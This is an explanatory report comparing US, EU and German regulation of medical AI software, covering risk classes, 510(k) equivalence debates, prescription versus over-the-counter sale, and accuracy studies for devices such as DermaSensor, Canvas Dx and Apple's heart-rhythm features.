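Rule 11 of the regulation covers software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

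The rule classifies software by the worst outcome a decision could cause, however unlikely that outcome is. A wrong decision can occasionally kill a patient with almost any significant disease, so a literal reading would put much software in class III. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the member states' regulators, is less strict. It maps the Forum's matrix onto the European classes. Diagnosis or treatment in a critical situation is class III. Driving management in a critical situation, or diagnosis or treatment in a serious one, is class IIb. Everything else in the matrix is class IIa.

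This still leaves little medical software in class I. A program that only informs decisions about a minor condition would be in class IIa and need a notified body's assessment. In the United States, a similar program might be exempt from review or fall outside device law.

Under Rule 22, a powered treatment device is in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. Examples include automated external defibrillators, which analyze the heart's rhythm to determine whether to give a shock, and closed-loop systems, which measure the patient's condition and adjust treatment in response. If an insulin pump sets its own dose from glucose readings, a false reading can lead to a wrong dose before anyone sees it.

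In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation to relax Rule 11 and allow more software into the lower risk classes. The existing rule applies unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt the revision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of duties. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device. Rule 11 therefore makes most diagnostic and therapeutic AI high-risk. Makers will have to control the quality of their training data, keep automatic logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust.

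Under the Act as passed, these duties start in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. On either date, makers selling devices in December 2026 do not yet have to comply. The proposed revision of the device regulation would also move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements to the device rules.

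### A skin-cancer checker under three schemes

Suppose a company develops an app for adults worried about a mole. The user photographs the mole and, without a doctor's involvement, the app reports that it is probably cancerous or probably harmless.

The US FDA has two class II types for software that assesses skin lesions. The March 2026 order covers one, for physicians trained in skin cancer, and FDA's *Product Classification* lists the other, for physicians without that training. Both are prescription devices, and neither is for use as a standalone diagnostic. The app has a different intended use, so it cannot use either as a predicate and starts in class III.

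The company could request De Novo classification in class II, but it would have to convince the FDA that special controls can make up for the absence of a physician. That may be difficult, because the FDA wrote in the March order that standalone use would present greater risks, and its panel had advised holding standalone devices to higher standards of sensitivity and specificity. If the company succeeded, the next maker of a similar app could probably use 510(k).

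The Forum's matrix is quicker to apply. One of the Forum's examples is software that analyzes a lesion's structure to identify whether it is malignant or benign. The Forum puts this software in category IV because the disease may be life-threatening, may need major treatment and may be time-sensitive. Under Rule 11, the software would be in European class III, because a patient who wrongly decides to ignore a melanoma could die.

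The schemes differ more if the company changes the product. The company might remove the diagnosis and tell patients only whether they should see a doctor, or it might sell the software to dermatologists as a second opinion on moles they already find suspicious.

| Version of the checker | United States | Forum | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells patients whether a mole is cancerous | III, unless De Novo moves it to II | IV | III |
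| Tells patients only whether to see a doctor | III, unless De Novo moves it to II | III | IIb under the guidance, III on a literal reading |
| Gives dermatologists a second opinion | II, through 510(k) | III | IIb under the guidance, III on a literal reading |

Removing the diagnosis lowers the app's category in the Forum's matrix and its class in the European guidance, because the app then drives clinical management instead of diagnosing. The change does little for safety, since a patient with melanoma who reads "no need to see a doctor" may stay at home just as readily as one who reads "probably harmless". In the United States, both versions start in the same class because neither has a predicate for unsupervised use by patients.

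Selling the product to dermatologists instead of patients affects its classification most in the United States. A specialist chooses which moles to test, examines them and can overrule the result. Yet the Forum's matrix and the European guidance give this version the same rating as the app that advises patients directly. The Forum's 2025 document would record the difference in users without changing the category. For this product, the American system better reflects who could stop an error, but it does so through separate decisions about each device type rather than a general rule.

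### The dispute over substantial equivalence

About 96% of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list were cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Kim, a researcher in law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues that this pathway is a poor fit for machine-learning models. A catheter with the same shape and material as an older one will probably behave like it, but two models with the same architecture can behave differently because their behavior depends on what they learned in training.

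Kim cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly retrained a language model, changing only the random starting values of its last layer. The accuracy of the resulting models varied by tens of percentage points. Similar technology is therefore weak evidence that two models perform equally well, even if it is good evidence that two catheters do.

Good results in one set of tests may not carry over to another either. A 2022 review that Kim cites compared the accuracy of 86 deep-learning systems for radiology on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Seventy were less accurate on the outside data, many only slightly but a few by more than 20%. A maker's own test data may therefore overstate its device's accuracy. The review covered algorithms in the research literature, so it does not show how often devices fail after clearance.

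Predicates can also form long chains, because a device cleared through 510(k) can become the predicate for the next one. Kim traced WRDensity, an AI program for assessing breast density that the FDA cleared in 2020, back to 1991 through a series of earlier devices, several of which did not use AI. In what critics call predicate creep, small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with the oldest, even if each comparison is reasonable.

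Kim also objects to the classes themselves. Only 16 of the 1,247 AI-enabled devices in Kim's count (1.3%) were in class III, compared with 22% of all devices that needed review between 2016 and 2024. This comparison is not entirely fair, because class III contains many implants and life-supporting machines. Kim's example of a program that analyzes snoring being in class II along with one that assesses strokes is more persuasive, though two class II devices can still face very different special controls. Kim would treat a device as riskier by default if a learned model is critical to its function.

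There is little evidence from clinical trials. Kim cites a 2024 study that found makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3% of authorized AI devices. Lunde later searched for registered prospective trials and found a similar share. The other devices may still have been tested, since makers can test image software on stored scans with known diagnoses. Such tests measure the software's accuracy, but not how doctors will respond to its output or whether patients will benefit.

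The 510(k) route can require testing, although Kim describes it as having no testing requirements. The FDA includes performance testing "as needed" in its description of substantial equivalence, and special controls can make particular tests compulsory. Some commenters on the skin-lesion order feared that leaving class III would weaken clinical testing. The FDA replied that device-specific testing would continue, and that makers must show that physicians assess lesions more accurately with the device than without it. Showing that a model resembles an older one does not meet that requirement.

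MelaFind and Nevisense use fixed algorithms. According to the FDA, an algorithm that changes during use would very likely raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, which would prevent a finding of equivalence.

This answers the criticism better for some device types than for others. By Kim's count, the five largest product categories contain nearly half of all authorized AI devices and have no special controls specific to AI or machine learning. Controls that don't mention AI can still be useful, since a requirement to measure sensitivity on unfamiliar scans would test any program. But controls written for older software may not require tests at several hospitals or across patient groups, where learned models often have trouble. The skin-lesion order shows what special controls can do, but its requirements are probably not typical.

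A retrained model may behave differently from the one the FDA cleared, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications, describing future changes and how they will assess them. Changes within the plan do not need another submission, according to the Congressional Research Service. This lets makers correct a faulty model more quickly, but the FDA agrees to the tests in advance and does not review each result before the new version reaches patients.

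Kim proposes regulating medical AI in the same way as drugs or creating a new FDA center for it. In 2024, Congress's audit office more cautiously recommended that the FDA identify the changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices properly. There is also pressure to loosen regulation. The law allows class II device types to be exempted from 510(k), and the Congressional Research Service reports that several types of AI radiology device had been under consideration for exemption. Makers of exempt devices would still have to meet any special controls, but the FDA would no longer check compliance before the first sale.

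## What prescription status requires and what it changes

The FDA decides a device's prescription status separately from its risk class. *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Medical Devices*, an FDA Q&A for manufacturers, notes that consumers can buy some devices in each of the three classes without a prescription. Class II includes both the prescription software for assessing skin lesions and the Apple Watch apps that check a wearer's heart rhythm without a doctor's involvement.

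The legal test for prescription status is whether a layperson could use the device safely by following written directions. Some risky devices, such as certain blood glucose monitors, are simple enough for consumers to manage, while a device that poses little danger in trained hands can still be useless or misleading to everyone else.

### Directions a layperson can follow

US law requires a device's labeling to include adequate directions for use. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions "under which the layman can use a device safely" and for its intended purposes. Directions can be inadequate if they omit or misstate what the device is for, the dose, how to prepare the device, or when, how often and how long to use it.

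This list fits physical devices, such as heating pads, better than software, but much of it applies to both. For a therapy app, for example, the dose is the length and number of sessions. The list is not exhaustive, and it does not mention how to interpret a result, which is often the hardest part of diagnostic software to explain.

Written directions alone cannot make some devices safe to use. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription devices* (2024) covers any device that is unsafe without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of its potential for harm, the method of using it, or the "collateral measures" it needs. A program that calculates insulin doses might qualify because of its potential for harm, and one that marks tumors on scans might qualify because of how it is used. A therapy program for severe depression might qualify because of the collateral measures it needs,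 since someone has to watch for a suicidal crisis.

Prescription status therefore exempts the maker from writing directions for laypeople, under certain conditions. The maker may sell the device only to a licensed practitioner or on a practitioner's order. The label must say "Rx only" or carry an equivalent warning. The labeling must also give practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including its indications, hazards, side effects and precautions. The sale of a scan-reading program to a hospital can meet these conditions even if no patient has a prescription.

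Patients may receive much less information than their doctors. When a practitioner or pharmacy gives a patient a prescription device, the labeling must show the practitioner's name and address and any directions or cautions in the order, but this rule does not require the order to include any. Special controls for a particular type of device can require instructions and warnings for patients.

### What the prescriber adds

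The need for supervision justifies prescription status, but the conditions attached to that status mostly concern the device's sale. A careful prescriber can do a good deal more than the federal prescription rule requires.

| What a prescriber can do | Problem it can prevent | What the prescription rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choose suitable patients | Use by people for whom the software is unreliable | An order given in the course of professional practice, with no set criteria |
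| Confirm the diagnosis | Treatment for the wrong condition | Nothing specific |
| Set limits on use | Using the software too much, too little or for too long | Passing on any limits in the order |
| Read the output | Acting on a false or misunderstood result | Nothing specific |
| Follow up | A patient getting worse unnoticed | Nothing specific |

Suppose a psychiatrist prescribes a therapy program for depression after an examination and sees the patient again two weeks later. An online clinic prescribes the same program to another patient based on a questionnaire and never follows up. Both sales could satisfy the federal device rule, although only the first patient receives much supervision.

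Other laws require more of the prescriber. States license and can discipline doctors, and a patient can sue a doctor whose careless prescribing or monitoring causes an injury. Special controls can also give the clinician a particular role, as they do for the skin-lesion devices. The FDA can require a company to describe that role in its labeling, but it does not regulate medical practice, so it has little power over a doctor who ignores the label.

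Doctors may also be unable to supervise the software properly. In its 2025 committee paper, the FDA warned that a clinician may not understand how to oversee generative AI for mental health, and may have no role in the patient's use of it unless the maker has built one in. A psychiatrist who can't see a patient's conversations with a therapy chatbot may learn of a crisis no sooner than if the patient had bought the program without a prescription.

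### Off-label use

Prescribers can also use a device in ways that the evidence for it does not cover. Off-label use is use for a condition, patient or purpose outside the device's authorization. Federal law allows practitioners to prescribe any legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Makers are not free to promote unauthorized uses, because doing so is evidence of a new intended use.

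Off-label use is common with drugs and often helps patients. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law review note, argues that AI calls for more caution because clinicians are not experts in it and may be unable to make a fully informed decision. It also criticizes the FDA for failing to address the problem. The note bases its argument on how the technology works, and would be stronger with figures on how often clinicians use AI devices off-label or how many patients this harms.

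The concern is still plausible. A doctor who gives an adult drug to a teenager can reason from the patient's weight and the drug's known effects on the body, but a doctor who uses an image program on a teenager may not know whether its training data included any teenagers. The program may also give no sign that the patient is unusual.

Consumers ignore labels too, and no professional has to approve their decision. Someone who already has high blood pressure might rely on a watch feature meant only for people without a diagnosis, and take the absence of an alert as a sign that their medication is working. The FDA therefore expects an over-the-counter device to have a low potential for "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

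### Who must be warned

Prescription status also affects who is legally responsible when a patient gets hurt. A manufacturer normally has to warn the consumer about a product's risks. But under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts apply in injury cases, the maker of a prescription product generally has to warn only the prescribing physician. The physician has a separate duty to tell the patient about the important risks.

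Suppose a company knows its heart monitor often misses short episodes of irregular rhythm. It warns the doctor, who never tells the patient. The patient ignores palpitations because the monitor shows nothing, and later has a stroke. The patient would probably lose a claim against the company for failure to warn, but might have a claim against the doctor. If the patient had bought the monitor over the counter, the company would have had to give the patient an adequate warning directly.

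The doctrine has exceptions, which vary by state. It mainly affects claims about warnings and does not protect a company that ships a faulty copy of its product. The Supreme Court has held that premarket approval blocks many injury claims under state law, but 510(k) clearance, the usual route for AI devices, generally does not.

When a device is sold over the counter, its maker has more people to warn, but users also take on more responsibility. A court may reduce or refuse compensation for someone who ignored an alert or used the software contrary to the label's warnings. Patients may therefore lose both the doctor's protection and part of their claim for damages, even if they never understood the warning.

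### Moving to over-the-counter sale

According to the FDA, good candidates for over-the-counter sale work outside healthcare settings and have benefits that outweigh their risks when consumers use them alone. Consumers must be able to use the labeling to diagnose their own condition, decide whether the device suits them, and treat and manage the condition without a professional's help. This standard is demanding for software because people may not be able to tell depression from thyroid disease, even though they can usually recognize a headache.

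A company that wants to drop the prescription requirement from a 510(k)-cleared device will probably need a new submission, even if the code is identical. Directions that work for a cardiologist may be unsafe for patients, so removing the requirement could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

The switch can still go through 510(k) if use by laypeople falls within the predicate's intended use. The maker may be able to establish this with data showing that laypeople can use the device safely and effectively. If the data raise a different question of safety or effectiveness, the maker may need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

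Three kinds of study test whether consumers can manage without a prescriber. FDA guidance for nonprescription drugs describes two of them: label comprehension studies, which test whether people understand the main messages on the label, and self-selection studies, which test whether they can apply the label to their own medical situation. The third kind, usability (or human factors) studies, tests whether people can operate the product correctly.

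Apple's high blood pressure feature, which is not for use in pregnancy, shows the difference between these studies. In a comprehension study, researchers might ask participants whether a pregnant woman should turn it on. In a self-selection study, they would recruit some pregnant women and see whether they decide against using it themselves. In a usability study, they might ask participants to set up the feature and explain what they would do after an alert. A pregnant woman could answer the comprehension question correctly but still decide to use the feature, for example because she assumes that the warning applies only late in pregnancy.

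Self-selection studies are easy to bias. In *5 Tips for Conducting Self-Selection Studies for Over-the-Counter Medical Devices*, Aronchick (2026), a usability specialist at a consultancy, advises researchers not to reveal what the product treats when they recruit participants. Participants should get only what a buyer would see, such as a sealed box or an app's opening screens. The researchers then compare each person's decision with their answers to a health questionnaire. According to Aronchick, the FDA expects a self-selection test even if the maker believes that a wrong choice could not cause serious harm.

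The FDA describes usability testing as simulated use by people who resemble the future buyers, in realistic surroundings that may include dim light and distractions. The participants should include Americans, because units of measurement and language differences can affect how people understand instructions.

According to Aronchick, FDA officials reported that requests to review human factors work on over-the-counter devices of all kinds, not only software, rose from 10 in 2018 to 102 in 2023. When Aronchick wrote in March 2026, the agency had not issued formal guidance on self-selection studies for devices, so companies were relying on presentations and on comments about their own applications.

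None of these studies shows whether the software is accurate, and an hour of simulated use can't show what people will do after a year without an alert. Real-world data from the prescription version may help, and the FDA says it may consider such data for a switch. But prescribers selected the people in those data, so the data are weak evidence of how well buyers would select themselves.

### A video game for attention deficit

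Akili Interactive has sold prescription and nonprescription versions of the same video game treatment. The FDA authorized EndeavorRx, the prescription game for children with ADHD, through the De Novo pathway in June 2020. Managed Healthcare Executive's *First Ever Therapeutic Video Game for Adult ADHD Approved by FDA* reports that 68% of the children in a trial had a clinically meaningful change after two months of play. The recommended dose is 25 minutes a day, five days a week.

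The benefits in daily life were less clear. Players improved on the computerized Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), but PsychiatryOnline reports that they did not differ significantly from the comparison group on other ADHD scales. A researcher not connected with the company asked whether the game would "make a difference in how children function with family or friends".

Akili launched an adult version, EndeavorOTC, in June 2023. Medtech Insight's *Akili Introduces Adult Version Of Video Game Therapy To Lessen ADHD Symptoms* reported that the company still planned to seek FDA clearance. Akili could sell the game in the meantime because the FDA had relaxed enforcement for some digital psychiatric treatments during the COVID-19 pandemic. For about a year, adults could buy a treatment for a psychiatric disorder without a prescription or a completed FDA review.

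The FDA received Akili's 510(k) application for the game EndeavorOTC in October 2023 and cleared it in June 2024. RegDataLab's *510(k) K233496*, a copy of the public record, lists the game in class II, under the regulation that the FDA created for the children's version. Removing the prescription requirement changed neither the risk class nor the device type.

Medical Design Development's *FDA Clears Video Game for Treating Adults With ADHD* describes the supporting study, in which 221 adults with a verified ADHD diagnosis all played the game for six weeks. On the TOVA attention score, 83% improved, and 72.5% reported at least some improvement in their quality of life, according to Medical Device Network's *Akali swings FDA approval for first ADHD treatment game*.

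The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the game. Some participants may have scored better because they had taken the test before or expected to improve. For over-the-counter sale, a bigger limitation is that the researchers had confirmed that each participant had ADHD, whereas a person who downloads the game from an app store may only suspect it. If depression or a sleep disorder is causing that person's poor concentration, the results give little indication of whether the game will help.

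Akili warns that the game should not replace any other treatment and should be part of a program that may include medication or therapy directed by a clinician (HMP Global Learning Network, 2024). Akili assumes here that some buyers have a clinician, and buyers without one can't easily follow the advice.

Over-the-counter sale made the game easier to get. When the FDA cleared it, a subscription cost $24.99 a month or $129.99 a year, and buyers did not need an appointment. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how removing the prescriber affected safety or effectiveness, because Akili changed the patients from children to adults at the same time.

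### Smartwatch alerts

Apple's heart-rhythm apps were over-the-counter products from the start. In September 2018, the FDA authorized two of them through De Novo as class II devices. One records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, when the wearer touches the watch. The other checks the pulse in the background and notifies the wearer of an irregular rhythm that suggests atrial fibrillation. Apple later added notifications for high blood pressure.

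| Feature | Sensitivity | Specificity | Limits stated in the labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG app | 98.3% | 99.6% | Wearers should not act on a result without consulting a professional |
| Irregular rhythm notification | Not established for the general public | Not established for the general public | It will not catch every episode, and no alert does not mean no disease |
| High blood pressure notification | 41.2% | 92.3% | Not for people under 22, pregnant women or anyone already diagnosed |

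The ECG figures come from Apple's clinical study and apply only to recordings that the app could classify. They are high partly because the app has a narrow task, which is to distinguish atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm at the moment of recording. It can't detect an episode that ended an hour earlier. The app also keeps the trace, so a cardiologist can review it and overrule the result.

Accuracy is harder to measure for background notifications. In the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled about 419,000 watch owners, researchers mailed ECG patches to people who had received a notification. Of the 450 who returned usable patches, 34% had atrial fibrillation while wearing one. The other notifications may still have been correct, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes and the patch arrived days later. When participants received a notification while wearing the patch, the patch showed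 atrial fibrillation 84% of the time. The researchers did not send patches to people without notifications, so they could not measure how many cases the watch missed.

The high blood pressure feature misses more than half of cases. A maker may reasonably accept many misses in a product that millions of people wear, to avoid flooding clinics with false alarms. A miss does no harm to someone who would not have had a blood pressure check anyway, but other wearers may skip a check because they are falsely reassured.

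The FDA's regulations for both heart-rhythm apps state that they are "not intended to provide a diagnosis". In a survey about AI symptom checkers, however, 84% of respondents regarded them as diagnostic tools, and about 16% said they used them to get medical advice without seeing a doctor. Symptom checkers differ from heart-rhythm apps, and the survey measured opinions rather than injuries. Still, it suggests that a disclaimer may do more to describe a product's legal status than to change how people use it.

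### Should self-diagnosis apps require a prescription?

Some legal scholars argue that the FDA should require a prescription for the riskier self-diagnosis apps. A doctor could choose suitable users and explain false results in a conversation, which is harder to skip than a label. The FDA's outside advisers also discussed access to mental health software in November 2025. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, experts called for distinguishing products sold directly to consumers from prescription devices with clinical oversight.

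Low cost makes the problem worse because people can repeat the test as often as they like. Suppose a mole checker has 95% specificity and a user scans ten harmless moles. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A false alarm costs the app's maker little if someone else pays for the biopsy. In *Direct-to-Consumer Medical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn that such alarms could burden public health systems and insurers, and they want regulators to consider the social costs of widespread use as well as each app's technical performance.

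Opponents reply that a prescription requirement may leave someone without insurance or a nearby doctor with no test at all. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, emphasizes cost, access and consumers' freedom to make their own decisions. One of its main examples is Doctronic, an AI service that handles prescription refills in Utah. This example is weak support for self-diagnosis because a clinician has normally already decided to prescribe the drug being refilled.

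Device makers object to treating all software for patients as especially risky. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber represents companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but this distinction is sound. The Chamber also asks the FDA to weigh the risk of sending people to a doctor needlessly as well as the risk of failing to send those who need one. It accepts the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive.

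The people who would gain most from easier access may also be the most exposed to errors. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that disadvantaged users of health chatbots are more likely to get wrong answers, because the answers depend on how well people judge and describe their own symptoms. These users also have a financial reason to believe a false negative, because it lets them avoid paying for a doctor's visit that might cost $200.

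Both sides are partly right, because the best rule depends on what people would otherwise do and how easily they can check a result. Users can check a high blood pressure alert with an inexpensive test at home, and the feature may reach people who never see a doctor. The case for requiring a prescription is stronger for a mole checker, because no home test can confirm that a mole is harmless, and a false negative may keep someone from a dermatologist they would otherwise have visited. But a prescription requirement would protect users only if prescribers examined the mole, and it might lead some people to use general-purpose chatbots instead.

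### Prescribed apps in Germany

In Germany, a prescription for a health app mainly determines who pays for it. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists have been able to prescribe apps from a list kept by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and public health insurers cover the cost. Patients can also ask their insurer for a listed app without a prescription if they can show they have the relevant diagnosis.

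An app must be a legal medical device under European rules before it can join the list. Its maker must also meet standards for safety and data protection and show that the app improves patients' health or care. The app can join provisionally while the maker collects this evidence. This gives companies a financial reason to produce evidence even for low-risk apps, which might never face an FDA review in the United States.

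The EU's Medical Device Regulation leaves each member state to decide whether certain devices require a medical prescription, so a notified body can certify a diagnostic app without settling whether patients in Germany or France need a doctor's order to use it. Germany does restrict some devices to prescription, but listing an app as reimbursable does not make it prescription-only. Patients there can often buy a listed app privately without a prescription or proof of diagnosis, whereas US patients can't legally buy a prescription app without a prescription.

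## What diagnostic software must show

Doctors and patients can't judge a diagnostic result without knowing how often such results are wrong. For most diagnostic software, the maker has to measure this before the FDA will authorize the product. The required measurements depend partly on how much of the decision the software leaves to a clinician.

### How makers measure accuracy

A study of accuracy needs a reference standard, which is the best available way to find out whether each patient has the condition. For skin cancer, this is usually a biopsy that a pathologist examines under a microscope. No tissue sample can show whether a child has autism, so the reference standard is a diagnosis by specialists. If the specialists are wrong, the study will count some of the software's correct answers as errors.

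The reference standard also affects which cases a study can include. The FDA's advisers on skin-lesion software generally wanted biopsies, but some would have accepted expert consensus for certain benign lesions. Doctors rarely biopsy moles that look harmless, so a study that requires biopsies leaves out most moles.

In standalone testing, the software analyzes new cases without a clinician's help. Its score depends heavily on the choice of cases, because a melanoma is easy to tell from a freckle but hard to tell from a dark, irregular mole. The FDA's March 2026 order on skin-lesion devices therefore requires dermatologists or similar users to select the test lesions. The maker must also justify the range of benign lesions resembling cancer in the test.

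Reader studies test how clinicians respond to the software's output. Clinicians judge the same cases with and without it, and researchers compare both sets of decisions with the reference standard. In some studies, clinicians decide first and then see the output, which imitates a second opinion. They often work from stored images, and they know that their mistakes will not harm patients.

A device can score well overall and still perform poorly in a small group. The March order requires testing across ages and skin types. It also requires labels to describe the patients whose data trained the algorithm and to name groups for whom the maker has not validated the device. Makers must keep collecting data after release unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

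The evidence required of diagnostic software changes with how independently the software works. The four types below are listed from least to most independent. All are class II prescription devices, and each type began with a De Novo authorization.

| First device, year authorized | Regulation | Output | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContaCT, 2018 | 21 CFR 892.2080 | An alert about a brain scan | Hospital stroke specialists |
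| DermaSensor, 2024 | 21 CFR 878.1830 | "Investigate Further" or "Monitor" | Physicians who are not dermatologists |
| Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid (now Canvas Dx), 2021 | 21 CFR 882.1491 | Positive, negative or no result | Clinicians assessing young children |
| IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), 2018 | 21 CFR 886.1100 | Refer to an eye specialist, or retest in 12 months | Primary-care staff |

### Stroke alerts that reorder the worklist

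Under the FDA's regulation, triage software such as ContaCT, which alerts specialists to possible blocked arteries, may not mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the queue. A radiologist still reads every scan in the usual way.

The company tested the program on 300 stored scans, using two neuroradiologists' readings as the reference standard. The program's sensitivity was 87.8% and its specificity was 89.6%. The special controls also require evidence of effective triage, such as a shorter time to review, because an accurate alert is useless if it arrives after the radiologist has called the specialist. In the company's comparison, the program notified specialists about 50 minutes sooner on average than the usual process.

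The design is meant to keep urgent scans from waiting in line. It allows for missed blockages, about one in eight in the study, because unflagged scans stay in the queue. But those scans may be read later than they would have been without the software. If it wrongly moves five scans ahead of an unflagged stroke and each takes five minutes to read, the patient waits 25 minutes longer.

Faster alerts do not shorten the time to treatment by the same amount, because the hospital still has to assess the patient and assemble a team. In a 2023 randomized trial at four stroke centers in the Houston area, automated alerts cut the time from arrival to the start of clot removal by about 11 minutes.

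### A skin-cancer aid that flags most lesions

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a lesion and analyzes the light that scatters back. It is for patients aged 40 or older with a lesion that a physician already finds suspicious, and it helps the physician decide whether to refer them to a dermatologist. A positive result includes a score from 1 to 10 for how similar the lesion is to cancer.

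The main study took place at 22 primary-care sites in the United States and Australia. According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, 30 physicians enrolled 1,005 patients with 1,579 suspicious lesions. They scanned and biopsied every lesion without seeing the device's results. "High-risk" here means melanoma, severely atypical moles, and the two most common skin cancers, basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma.

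| Device result | High-risk lesions | Benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate Further | 214 | 1,074 |
| Monitor | 10 | 281 |
| Total | 224 | 1,355 |

The device had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7%. The physicians' judgments of the same lesions had a sensitivity of 83.0% and a specificity of 54.2%. The device therefore caught about 28 more high-risk lesions than the physicians did, but wrongly flagged about 450 more benign ones, or 16 extra false alarms for each extra high-risk lesion found.

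A doctor could also catch more cancers without the device by referring almost everyone, and the device is only slightly better than that. The FDA estimated that if the physicians had lowered their own threshold for referral until they matched the device's sensitivity, their specificity would have fallen to 9.0%.

The device is designed to avoid missing cancers, even if that means more false alarms. The FDA accepted the low specificity because a missed melanoma is much more dangerous than an unnecessary referral and the result is only one part of the doctor's decision. A dermatologist can also dismiss a false alarm by looking at the lesion. MelaFind, the earlier device for dermatologists, had a specificity of about 10%, and Dermatology Times' *AI Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* links its withdrawal from the market to unnecessary biopsies.

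Three reader studies tested whether the device's result improved primary-care physicians' decisions. The physicians looked at images of lesions and decided whether to refer the patient.

| Lesions in the study | Physicians | Sensitivity without and with device | Specificity without and with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cancers | 108 | 82.0%, 91.4% | 44.2%, 32.4% |
| Mostly pigmented | 77 | 80.5%, 86.3% | 45.7%, 35.1% |
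| Suggestive of melanoma | 118 | 73.7%, 81.8% | 44.2%, 38.6% |

In each study, the physicians caught more cancers with the device but also referred more patients who had none. The device also sometimes made them miss a cancer. In an analysis of the second study, physicians changed 248 decisions from a wrong "do not refer" to a correct "refer" after seeing the device's result, but they changed 49 from a correct "refer" to a wrong "do not refer".

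The device was also worse at detecting melanoma, the most dangerous of the three cancers, than its overall sensitivity suggests. It detected 24 of the 29 melanomas in the main study, or 83%. Melanomas made up 13% of the high-risk lesions but half of the ten that the device missed.

Negative results were also hard to reproduce. When physicians scanned the same lesion twice, a negative result recurred only about 46% of the time, compared with 95% for a positive result. A doctor who rescans a lesion after a "Monitor" result may well get "Investigate Further". The FDA considered this acceptable given the clinical results and included the figures in the labeling.

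The evidence for some subgroups is limited. The device caught five of seven melanomas and severely atypical moles in people under 40, who are outside the authorized age range. Only 18 participants had the darkest of six skin types. Across the three darker types, the study included 12 melanomas and severely atypical moles, of which the device caught ten and the physicians eight. That is encouraging, but one or two different results would substantially change the comparison.

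The label therefore tells doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer people with darker skin who have suspicious pigmented lesions. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA also required further testing after release in groups underrepresented in the earlier studies. A later company-funded study at four dermatology offices showed the same basic trade-off, with 97.0% sensitivity and 26.2% specificity.

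### An autism aid that may give no answer

Canvas Dx is for children aged 18 to 72 months whose parents or clinicians are concerned about their development. A parent answers questions and uploads videos of the child, trained analysts describe the behavior in the videos, and the child's clinician fills in a separate questionnaire. A machine-learning algorithm turns this information into a score between 1 and 6. A score above an upper threshold is positive for autism, a score below a lower threshold is negative, and a score in between produces no result.

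The FDA's November 2025 committee paper includes autism aids among digital mental health devices but states that none of those devices use AI. This appears to be a mistake, because the agency's 2021 decision on Canvas Dx, an autism aid, describes a machine-learning algorithm.

The order in the Federal Register (2022) added the device type to the regulations. The special controls require makers to compare the software with a reference method of diagnosis and report its sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. Makers must also show that clinicians can use the software correctly, and must explain in the labeling how they set its thresholds.

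The study behind the authorization took place at 14 American sites. Innolitics' *Cognoa ASD Diagnosis Aid*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, explains that a specialist assessed each child and a second reviewed a video of the assessment. If they disagreed, a third decided. None of the people who supplied information to the software saw the others' answers.

The device gave an answer for 135 of the 425 children who completed the study. Among those 135, its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 78.9%. It missed one child with autism and wrongly identified 15 children as autistic. The other 290 children, or 68%, got no result, and 58 of them had autism.

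Those accuracy figures leave out every child without a result. A clinic still has to decide what to do with these children, and its real accuracy depends on that decision.

| How the clinic treats "no result" | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves those children out, as in the published figures | 98.4% | 78.9% |
| As negative | 51.6% | 95.0% |
| As positive | 99.2% | 18.5% |

If the clinic treated "no result" as a negative, it would miss 59 of the 122 children with autism, and if it treated "no result" as a positive, it would wrongly label 247 of the 303 without autism. The only reasonable option is further testing, which the labeling recommends, but families who get no result still need the specialist they may have hoped to avoid.

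The software is designed to avoid wrong answers, even if that means giving some children no answer. This makes sense when a wrong answer would end the search for a diagnosis. But the children who get no answer are often the hardest to diagnose. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorized products, notes that indeterminate results are common when a child has complex symptoms or other conditions.

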